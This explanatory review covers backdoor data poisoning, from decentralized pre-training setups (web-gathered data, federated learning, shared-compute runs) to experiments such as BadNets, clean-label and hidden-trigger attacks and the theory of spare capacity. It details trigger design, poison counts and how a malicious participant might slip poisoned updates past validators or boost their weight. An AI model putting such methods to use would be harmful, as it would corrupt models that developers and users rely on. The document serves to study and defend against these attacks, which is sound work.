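# Backdoor data poisoning in decentralized pre-training

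## What a data backdoor is and what "decentralized" means in pre-training

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. When a small mark, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs it behaves like a normal model. An attacker can plant a backdoor without direct access to the model by adding altered examples to its training data, which is called data poisoning. This is a particular worry for models trained on billions of web pages and images, because nobody reads a dataset of that size and many people control parts of it. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, to 2017.

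### Terms and notation

Suppose a developer trains a classifier f, a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, on a clean dataset D of images x with correct labels y. An attacker adds a set P of poisoned samples. The developer, who does not know this, trains on

D′ = D ∪ P.

If the attacker alters samples already in D, the altered versions replace the originals. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds the trigger τ to an ordinary image x, producing x′ = x ⊕ τ, and changes its label to the target class t. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) uses a 16 by 16 pixel checkerboard patch as τ, placed either always in the upper left corner or at random. D′ holds many images whose labels depend on what they show and a few whose labels depend only on the patch. A model that learns both patterns fits all of D′.

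Triggers can take forms other than patches. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, distinguishes static triggers, which look the same on every input, from dynamic triggers, which the attacker computes separately for each input.

The poison count is the number of samples in P, and the poison rate is that number divided by the size of D′. Carlini and Terzis, for instance, poisoned 300 of the 3 million captioned images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, a rate of 0.01%. At the same rate, a dataset of 400 million images would take 40,000 poisoned samples. Larger datasets are therefore safer if an attack's success depends on the poison rate, but not if it depends on the poison count.

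Backdoor attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, call an attack dirty-label when the attacker replaces the true label with the target class, and clean-label when every label stays correct. A clean-label attacker might add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but they suit cases where the attacker doesn't control the labelling. For example, a malware writer can submit files to a threat-intelligence service, while antivirus software assigns the labels.

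Two numbers describe the result. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives them as probabilities over clean test data:

- clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]
- attack success rate = Pr[ f(x′) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class. *SoK* omits this condition and defines the attack success rate over all triggered inputs, as do Arazzi and Nocera. Under their definition, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the stamped images show the target class. With a thousand classes, the difference is negligible.

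The attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. A tester can compute clean accuracy from any labelled test set but needs τ to compute the attack success rate, so ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor.

### Attacks that are easy to confuse with a backdoor

Some poisoning aims to make a model perform badly in general. NIST calls this availability poisoning and gives the example of spam emails stuffed with words from legitimate mail, which make a spam filter reject real messages. The damage shows up in standard performance figures, so the owner usually notices.

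In targeted poisoning, which is harder to notice, the attacker picks one test input and makes the model get it wrong without using a trigger. Carlini and Terzis needed only three poisoned samples among 3 million to make a model assign a chosen image to a chosen class in 40% of attempts. This attack affects only the chosen image, whereas a backdoor works on any image to which the attacker can add the trigger.

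Adversarial examples require no poisoning and work against models trained honestly on clean data. The attacker searches at test time for a small change to the input that exploits errors the model already makes, and such changes often work on other models trained for the same task. A backdoor trigger should have little effect on a model that never saw the poisoned samples, because a model learns the response to the trigger from those samples. The attacker must therefore act twice, once to plant the rule in training and once to present the trigger at test time. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

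### Pre-training, encoders and downstream tasks

Developers now build most large models in two steps. The first, pre-training, is general training on a very large dataset. The second adapts the model to particular jobs, called downstream tasks. During pre-training, a language model typically learns to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training on images often produces an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI's CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions by contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of non-matching pairs further apart. A user can then train a small classifier on the embeddings, or write descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and pick the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

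An encoder has no classes, so the attacker can only push the embeddings of triggered images towards those of captions about the target class, and hope that a later classifier assigns them to that class. Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker has no control over how the encoder is used downstream. The attack success rate can be measured only after somebody builds a classifier on the encoder. The person downstream also has limited information. Arazzi and Nocera describe an auditor who has the finished model and a small set of clean samples, but doesn't have the pre-training data or know the trigger.

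### Three arrangements that share one name

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses "decentralized training" both for technology companies linking their own distant data centres and for strangers pooling computers over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, makes the same distinction. The risk of poisoning depends on who controls the data and who controls the training. Linking data centres under one owner therefore changes it little, since one organisation still runs every step.

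In **central training on web-gathered data**, one developer runs the training and only the data is decentralized. Some of the data comes from URL-list datasets, in which a maintainer publishes web addresses with captions and each user downloads the images later. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion address-caption pairs, and its images fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the user receives, and that an attacker can gain that control by buying an expired domain. This attacker can change images but not captions, cannot add or remove addresses, and has no control over the training. Carlini and Terzis had assumed a somewhat stronger attacker, who also writes the caption. Other datasets are snapshots, such as the regular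 copies of Wikipedia, and an attacker has to change the content before it is copied.

The developer ends up with every sample and could in principle look at any of them, but there are too many to check them all. The maintainer of a URL list, by contrast, never sees what later users download, and unless the list includes cryptographic fingerprints of the images, users cannot tell whether they got the same images the maintainer saw.

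**Federated and peer-to-peer training.** Hospitals or banks may want a joint model but be unable to pool their records. In federated learning, each participant trains the current model on its own data and sends only an update, the change in the model's parameters, to a server that combines the updates, for example by averaging them. Peer-to-peer versions have no server. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies organisations that adapt a shared language model by swapping adapters, which are small trainable add-ons, with their neighbours in a network. A single malicious node could backdoor the adapters of nodes that had never seen a poisoned example. The paper covers adaptation, not pre-training, but both have the same inspection problem. Participants see at most one another's updates and never the data, so the privacy that motivates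 the arrangement also hides poisoned samples.

**Shared computing.** When the data isn't secret but hardware is scarce, participants contribute machines to train one model on an agreed corpus. They can divide the work in two ways.

Participants in decentralized pre-training can each hold a full copy of the model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in a run that anyone could join. Each participant downloaded assigned portions of the corpus, took 30 training steps and uploaded a compressed update. At most 20 updates entered the average in each round. A program called a validator measured how much a sample of the updates reduced the model's prediction error on small batches of text. It gave a negative score to any participant whose update helped more on random text than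 on the assigned text. This is a sensible test of whether participants did their assigned work, but it does not establish that they trained on nothing else. An update computed from the assigned text plus some samples containing a backdoor trigger might well pass, because ordinary batches would not contain the trigger. This is an inference from the scoring rule, not a measured result. Earlier runs such as INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants, which reduces the number of possible attackers but does not limit what an admitted one can do.

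Contributors can also each hold part of the model, an approach called pipeline parallelism. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and trained it over 40 days on 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Each contributor's machine held one stage. Separate programs called trainers, which hold no parameters, drew text from the corpus and carried the intermediate results between stages. A machine holding a middle stage receives and returns blocks of numbers and never handles text. Whoever runs a trainer decides what text goes in. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was less decentralized than the design aims to be, since it needed machines belonging to the company Pluralis, and only those machines averaged the weights.

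*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, assumes that honest workers hold the first and last layers, because those layers process the data and compute the error. Under that assumption, the other participants can corrupt the numbers they pass on but cannot poison a sample. They may still learn something about the data, since *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) demonstrates that a malicious stage can recover training text from the numbers it receives.

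| Arrangement | Who can alter data | Who can alter updates | Who can inspect what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-gathered data, central training | Anyone who controls a listed address or edits a page before a snapshot | Only the developer | The developer: all data and the whole model |
| Federated or peer-to-peer | Each participant, for its own private data | Each participant, for its own update | Server or neighbours: updates, not data |
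| Shared computing, full copies | Web sources of the corpus; each participant, on its own machine | Each participant, for its own update | Participants: the corpus, the model and submitted updates, not one another's local training |
| Shared computing, parts of a model | Web sources of the corpus; whoever feeds in the text | Each participant, for its own stage | Contributors: their own stage and the numbers that reach it |

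Training runs that share computing over the internet are still small. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest had used about 1,000 times less computation than the frontier models at the time. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), which is within the range Epoch AI gave for those earlier runs. For the biggest models, then, the most important form of decentralization is gathering data from the web.

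### Controlling data and controlling training

An attacker who controls only data chooses P, and someone else then trains the model using code the attacker hasn't tampered with. The poisoned samples have to get through the developer's filters and still influence the model when mixed with millions or billions of clean ones. The attacker cannot decide how often or when the model trains on them.

A participant in federated learning, or in shared computing with full copies of the model, chooses which update to send. A malicious participant can do everything a data-only attacker could do with the same local data, by adding the trigger to some samples and then training honestly. They can also repeat the poisoned samples as often as they like, change the training objective, or shape the update to resemble honest ones.

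Participants may also be able to magnify their influence on the model. Suppose a server averages the updates of R participants with equal weight, and one of them wants to move the shared model by an amount δ. Averaging would shrink δ to δ/R, so the attacker sends R × δ instead. With 20 participants, the attacker's update is 20 times as large as the intended change. NIST calls this model replacement or model boosting. Covenant-72B guards against it by scaling each update relative to the median update size, which limits an attacker to about one-twentieth of the total influence in a full round. By comparison, someone who controls one image on the web controls one training sample in hundreds of millions and can't increase its weight.

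Pipeline parallelism does not fit this ranking, because an attacker who holds one stage of the pipeline and an attacker who controls only data can each do things the other cannot. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who holds a middle stage and controls neither the dataset nor the whole model. This attacker could not poison the data but still managed to plant a backdoor, though in post-training rather than pre-training.

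An attacker who controls only data is weaker but can gain access much more easily. Participating in Covenant-72B required at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors, while poisoning a web dataset may require only a web page. The same page can also reach shared-computing runs, because the main corpora of Covenant-72B and the Agora run are both web text.

These differences affect whether an experimental result in one setting applies to another. If poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor, a participant who controls local training on the same data can do at least as well. But a backdoor that needed a manipulated update is little evidence of how dangerous a poisoned web page is. Defences also depend on the setting: screening participants' updates does not help a developer who trains alone, because there are no outside updates to screen.

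## Experiments on labelled images

The first backdoor experiments used small datasets of labelled images, which make it convenient to train the same network with and without poisoned samples and compare the two. In the earliest experiment, the attacker controlled the whole training process, so on its own it is weak evidence about poisoned web pages. In later experiments the attacker did not have this control, and some of these attacks also needed no wrong labels or no visible trigger.

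### One bright pixel

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who pays an outside company, the attacker, to train a network. The user chooses the network's design and tests the finished model on images the company has never seen.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. The baseline was a small convolutional network, which slides filters over the image to detect local patterns. It classified 99.5% of clean test digits correctly. To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues:

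1. copied a random share of the training images
2. brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy
3. gave each copy the label the attacker wanted
4. added the copies to the training set and retrained the network.

The training was mostly ordinary, but in some runs the researchers had to change the step size or batch size before the training error converged. A company that runs the training can do this, unlike someone who only supplies data. The researchers also checked that the corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

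In the single-target version, the trigger made the network classify one particular digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell slightly. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label.

The all-to-all version was more demanding because the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. The same network learned both this task and ordinary digit recognition, with no added parts. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the baseline, and it failed to give the attacker's intended digit on 0.56% of triggered images.

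### Traffic signs, and a loss that the average hides

Gu and colleagues then attacked a system that finds and classifies US traffic signs in photographs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. They pasted a trigger onto stop signs in the training images and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

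| Accuracy (%) | No backdoor | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of marked stop signs. The network also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it as a speed limit sign, with 95% confidence.

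All three backdoors made the network worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, the target class. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on these signs fell by 12 points, while average accuracy fell by only 2.9. A user who compared the network's accuracy on each class with that of a model without a backdoor might have become suspicious, but would have needed such a model. The average also becomes less informative as the number of classes grows. With a thousand equally common classes, a 12-point fall in one of them would lower the average by about 0.01 points.

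### Where the rule sits, and whether it survives retraining

In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles. Instead, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

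The next experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when somebody adapts the network to a new task. It used a US traffic-sign network whose trigger, a sticker, made it choose a random wrong class. A user downloads this network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network adapted from a US model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker itself explains only a small part of the drop.

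The backdoor survived but was much weaker. The trigger had cut accuracy on US signs to 1.3%, but the network still classified most Swedish signs correctly when the trigger was present. In this version of the attack, the attacker also could not choose which wrong answer the network gave.

Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons before the user downloaded the network. With a factor of 20, the adapted network was 45.1% accurate on triggered signs and 68.3% accurate on clean ones. A factor of 100 lowered these figures to 30.8% and 59.4%. This is good evidence that those neurons implement the backdoor. But the method requires editing the trained model, which an attacker who can only poison data cannot do.

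### Poisoning the data without running the training

The lowest poison rate that Gu and colleagues reported for the digits was 10%, and no attacker could realistically supply a tenth of a web-scale dataset. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that the attacker in Gu and colleagues' scenario controlled the training process and so had no reason to use fewer poisoned images. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. About 75 mislabelled images with a small pattern in the corner, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to create a very effective backdoor.

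Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who does not control training. The attacker adds a few samples to somebody else's dataset and knows neither the network's design nor the other training images. The victim trains a face-recognition system on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 90%. The same number was also enough when Chen and colleagues blended the sunglasses faintly into the training images and showed them at full strength only at test time.

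Fifty-seven images in 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.01% across the whole dataset. But the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of the images labelled with a typical target's name.

Models much simpler than a neural network can also be backdoored. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Their three models were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both give each pixel a weight and add up the results, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

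Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by attack success rate where there was poison, in per cent.

| Dataset and model | No poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 90.10 / 98.6 | 89.80 / 98.9 | 89.80 / 98.8 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 83.30 / 99.6 | 84.15 / 99.6 | 82.85 / 99.6 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.80 / 100 | 94.45 / 100 | 94.25 / 100 |
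| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 82.30 / 96.7 | 82.50 / 98.8 | 82.00 / 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 76.15 / 99.3 | 76.40 / 99.5 | 73.35 / 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 84.55 / 99.2 | 83.85 / 100 | 84.45 / 100 |

Most of the changes in clean accuracy are too small to mean much, since a single test image accounts for 0.05 points. The clearest exception is the SVM on Fashion-MNIST, which lost 3.3 points at 20% poison. Khan and Abusaqer also tried giving random wrong labels to unmarked images. At a rate of 20%, this lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 7 points, compared with a quarter of a point for the backdoor. The experiment can't show how few samples an attacker needs, because the attack was already close to its maximum success at the lowest poisoning rate (400 images).

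### Keeping the labels correct

All these attacks leave obvious evidence, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes mislabelled poison as often the easiest kind to detect. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to find images whose labels looked wrong. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

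Turner and colleagues found that the attack hardly works when the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, which leaves every label correct. Even when they marked a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. A network can recognise a marked bird by its beak and wings, so it hardly needs the mark to classify the image.

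Their solution was to make the poisoned images harder to recognise. Starting from an image x with its correct label y, they searched for a nearby image z that a separately trained classifier finds as difficult as possible:

z = arg max L(z, y), subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on the image, and ε limits the size of the change so that a person still sees a bird. They then added the trigger to z. The ordinary features of the image no longer predicted its label well, but the trigger did. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes, and clean accuracy showed no apparent change.

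Turner and colleagues also tested this explanation. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the network's loss on those images stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them. When they poisoned every image in the target class, the network relied on the trigger entirely and misclassified all clean images of that class. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to leave enough clean examples of the target class in the data.

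Randomly flipping and cropping training images, which many developers do to add variety, can also hinder the attack. It made a trigger in one corner almost useless, although repeating the trigger in all four corners restored the attack.

Turner and colleagues mostly assumed an attacker who knows the network's design and has data from all the classes. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that needs only examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with similarly little information, in a setting close to decentralized data collection. Several suppliers each provide one class of images, and one malicious supplier poisons its own images without changing their correct labels or seeing the other suppliers' data.

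This attacker gains an advantage by choosing which images to mark. Nguyen and colleagues used a publicly available pre-trained network to compute an embedding of each of the supplier's images. They scored each image by its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours and put the trigger on the highest-scoring ones. These images are harder to learn from their ordinary features, so the attacker gets much of the benefit of Turner's method without changing the images beyond adding the trigger.

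A checkerboard patch on 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images (0.5% of the dataset) gave an attack success rate of 31% against ResNet-18, a standard network. Choosing unusual images instead raised the rate to between 86% and 90%, depending on the pre-trained network. With 25 poisoned images, the *Narcissus* attack had a success rate of 56% when the images were chosen at random, 90% when they were hard and 13% when they were easy. The number of poisoned images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ones the attacker chose.

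The same patch mostly failed on a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. The attack succeeded about 6% of the time when the attacker chose images at random, and only 21% of the time with the best selection method and 300 poisoned images. A trigger of faint stripes across the whole image succeeded 49% to 59% of the time with the same number of images. Clean accuracy was about the same whether the attacker chose images at random or used a selection method, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report the accuracy of an unpoisoned model for comparison.

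### Hiding the trigger from the training data

Even with correct labels, an inspector might notice the same patch on many images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. They made slight changes to a picture from the target class, such as a dog, until a pre-trained network's internal features for it resembled those for a picture of a different object with the trigger. To a person, the altered picture still looked like a correctly labelled dog. A classifier trained on the network's features learned to associate the trigger's features with dogs.

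Saha and colleagues added 100 such images to 800 clean ones from the target class and trained a classifier to tell two classes apart. It labelled 98.2% of clean images correctly, but only 43.7% of images from the other class when they carried the trigger. Since there were only two classes, it assigned the remaining 56.3% to the target class. Mislabelled images with a visible trigger worked about as well in the same test, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack.

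However, the setting favoured the attacker, who knew which pre-trained network the victim would use. The victim also trained only the network's final layer. In a separate comparison, the attacker imitated features from an earlier layer, which the victim left unchanged. The attack weakened as the victim retrained more of the network, with accuracy on triggered images rising from 50.4% when the victim trained one layer to 64.6% when it trained three.

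Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, extended the idea to networks that the victim trains from scratch, with no fixed features to imitate. The attacker trains a stand-in network and works with its gradients, the directions in which training pushes its parameters. One gradient, g_adv, is the push that would make the network assign triggered images to the target class. The other, g_poison, is the push that comes from training on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker makes small changes to the poisoned images that minimise

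1 − cos(g_poison, g_adv),

so that the two pushes point in nearly the same direction. Ordinary training on the altered images then moves the network towards the backdoor. Souri and colleagues poisoned the images with the largest gradients and retrained the stand-in several times along the way, which raised the success rate considerably.

Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1%), and their attack succeeded 85% of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for a model trained on clean data. With 50 poisoned images, the attack's success rate was 25%. They also ran Turner's and Saha's attacks under the same conditions, with training from scratch and tight limits on visible changes, and neither attack's success rate exceeded about 5%.

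The experiments also used ImageNet, a much larger dataset of about 1.3 million photographs. With ResNet-18, poisoning 0.05% of the dataset gave the attack a success rate of 44%. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 67.8%, compared with 69.8% for a model trained on clean data. That gap is larger than in the CIFAR-10 tests, though some of it might come from differences in training.

*Sleeper Agent* is also a narrower attack than the strongest one in *BadNets*. Its trigger is meant to work on images from one chosen class, and results varied widely with the source and target classes and with how well the stand-in matched the victim's network. Poisons built on one ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time against other network designs, although combining several stand-ins helped. Souri and colleagues warn against assuming that methods developed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet will work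 on other problems.

### What small labelled datasets cannot show about pre-training

Most of these experiments use a single dataset size, so they cannot show whether an attacker would need the same poison count or the same poison rate with a much larger dataset. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared several attacks under common conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and found that success can depend strongly on dataset size even at a fixed rate. They concluded that the rate is a poor measure for comparing attacks.

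Their results also suggest that a success rate from one set-up may not hold in another. When they reproduced Saha's attack, it succeeded 69% of the time on a modified version of an older network, but as little as 18% of the time on ResNet-18. Random flips and crops weakened every attack they tried. These attacks were all designed to keep the labels correct, so attacks that simply add a patch to an image and mislabel it may be less fragile.

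In small experiments, the network also trains on each poisoned sample many times. Turner's training run amounted to 100 passes over CIFAR-10, and Nguyen's networks were trained for 300 passes over their data. Language-model pre-training usually goes through most of its text only once or a few times, so a poisoned sample has far fewer chances to affect the model.

Finally, nearly all these experiments train the model on poisoned data and test it on the same task. An attacker who poisons pre-training needs the backdoor to survive later training on clean data, for a task the attacker may not know. Saha's experiments instead start with a clean pre-trained network and poison the data used to adapt it. Only the Swedish traffic-sign experiment trains on poisoned data first and clean data second, and there the backdoor lost most of its strength, even though the user left the convolutional layers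 unchanged.

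## Theory of why the hidden rule costs little accuracy

In most of the experiments on labelled images, the trigger worked well and clean accuracy hardly changed. A classifier with one unused pixel is enough to show how both can happen at once.

### One unused pixel

Take a linear classifier that tells handwritten sevens from ones. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x_i (from 0 to 1), by a weight w_i and adds up the results:

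s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The classifier outputs "one" if the score s is positive and "seven" if s is negative. If the corner pixel is dark (x_c = 0) in every clean image, its term w_c × x_c is 0 for any weight w_c, so changing w_c from 0 to 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's output on any clean image.

An attacker now adds sevens with a lit corner (x_c = 1) and labels them "one". Suppose a typical clean seven scores −3, which logistic regression converts to a 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, probability that the image is a one. Lighting the corner adds w_c to the score, so any weight above 3 makes the model classify that seven as a one, and a weight of 6 raises the probability to 95%. If the clearest seven in the dataset scores −8, a weight just above 8 is enough to make the model classify every seven with a lit corner as a one.

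Training can find such a weight from the poisoned samples alone. After each image, logistic regression changes the corner weight by

η × x_c × (y − p),

where η is the step size, y is 1 for images labelled "one" and 0 for the others, and p is the model's current probability of "one". For a clean image x_c is 0, so the weight stays put. For a poisoned seven the change is η(1 − p). With η = 0.1 and all other weights fixed, the corner weight reaches 3 after about 40 poisoned samples and 6 after about 260.

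The number of clean images in between, whether 10,000 or 10 million, makes no difference. This suggests why the poison count may matter more than the poison rate, but it is only an intuition. In real training, the other weights move too. Each poisoned seven also pushes the weights for seven-like strokes towards "one", and clean sevens push them back. Many developers also use weight decay, which makes the poison rate matter again because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, then 100,000 clean steps between two poisoned samples erase 63% of the corner weight.

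*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) proves that, for linear models, the best classifier trained with a poisoned sample gives the same answers on clean data as the best classifier trained without it, provided the sample lies entirely in a direction that clean data never uses. An example is a black image with only the corner lit, when that corner is always black in clean images. One sample is enough to plant the backdoor if it is strong enough, and the required strength does not depend on the size of the dataset. However, the attacker may have to make the trigger several times stronger at test time than in training, which is impossible if the training pixel was already white. The paper also does not examine whether a defender would notice such an odd sample.

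### When clean images use the pixel too

Suppose instead that the corner is lit in 2% of clean images, equally often in both classes. A dataset of 60,000 images, half of them sevens, then has 600 correctly labeled sevens with a lit corner. If the attacker adds 100 poisoned sevens, only 100 of the 700 sevens with a lit corner are labeled "one". A model that cannot tell the poisoned sevens from the clean ones does best by answering "seven", so the backdoor fails.

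The number of poisoned samples the attacker needs is now proportional to the size of the dataset, at about 1%. That means more than 600 samples here, or more than 60,000 if the dataset has 6 million images. If the attack succeeds, the model also misclassifies the 600 clean sevens with a lit corner, which lowers clean accuracy by about one point.

Photographs are closer to this second case at the level of single pixels, since any pixel may be bright. But a particular checkerboard patch almost never occurs by chance, so it can serve as the unused pixel for a network that can detect the whole pattern.

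### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned the idea of unused room into a general condition. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, h* the true labelling rule and D the distribution of clean inputs. Their "memorization capacity" is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k that the learner can label in any way it likes without giving up accuracy on clean data. Formally, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier h in H must satisfy

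- h(x) = b_i for every x in X_i
- Pr[ h(x) = h*(x) ] = 1 for x drawn from D.

A backdoor needs room for one such set, namely the triggered versions of all images outside the target class. Manoj and Blum consider two classes, mislabelled poisoned samples and a trigger that leaves the true class unchanged. The learner picks a classifier with as few training errors as possible. They prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least one, and that none exists if it is zero. When it exists, the attacker needs a number of poisoned samples of the order of

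(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers H is. The formula does not include the number of clean samples, so the poison rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Linear classifiers can meet or fail the condition. If images have d pixels but clean images vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s, so one unused pixel is enough to meet the condition. With many unused directions, the attacker doesn't need to know the data, because a random direction probably works as a trigger. If clean data instead fill a solid convex region and triggered inputs must stay inside it, the capacity is zero, because any shift of the dividing line changes the answer on some clean inputs.

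More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space. For example, Manoj and Blum consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch between the two answers at most d times. If the true rule switches only s times, the learner can memorise at least (d − s)/2 irrelevant sets, rounded down, because each set takes two switches, one to the wrong answer and one back.

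The theorem is more useful for showing that the number of poisoned samples needed can be independent of dataset size than for estimating that number. For linear classifiers on 784-pixel digits, VC(H) is 785. With ε = 10%, the formula gives 7,850 samples before applying an unspecified constant, compared with a few dozen in the pixel example. For networks with billions of parameters, the number required for the theorem's guarantee can exceed any realistic poison count. The proof also relies on a learner that fits every training sample, including the poisoned ones, but language-model pre-training does not fit all of its text.

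Manoj and Blum also derive a defence. Suppose the defender knows the family of possible triggers, though not the one in use, and trains a classifier to give the right answer on every training image under every trigger in the family. A seven with a lit corner must then count as a seven, which contradicts the poisoned labels. With enough data, either the contradiction causes a high training error and the defender rejects the dataset, or the classifier is robust to the backdoor. They also prove that learning a robust classifier is nearly equivalent to filtering out enough of the poisoned samples. However, the defender may not know the family, and even if they do, the computation may be intractable.

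### Which triggers work best

An all-or-nothing condition cannot rank triggers. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, instead bound the poisoned model's error on clean and on triggered inputs. Let ρ be the poison rate and R the model's error on the poisoned mixture it was trained on. Leaving out terms that shrink as the trigger moves away from the clean data, the bounds are

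- error on clean inputs ≤ R / (1 − ρ)
- error on triggered inputs ≤ R / ρ.

At a poison rate of 1%, the first bound is 1.01 × R and the second is 100 × R. A low poison rate therefore guarantees a small loss on clean inputs but guarantees little about the trigger. These are upper limits, so the attack may work much better than the second bound suggests.

The omitted terms depend on how often clean data resemble data with the trigger. Wang and colleagues show that for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, the best trigger of a given size points in the direction where clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, as with the dark corner, an arbitrarily faint trigger eventually succeeds as the dataset grows. These results assume that the poison rate stays fixed as the dataset grows, and Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the rate shrinks towards zero.

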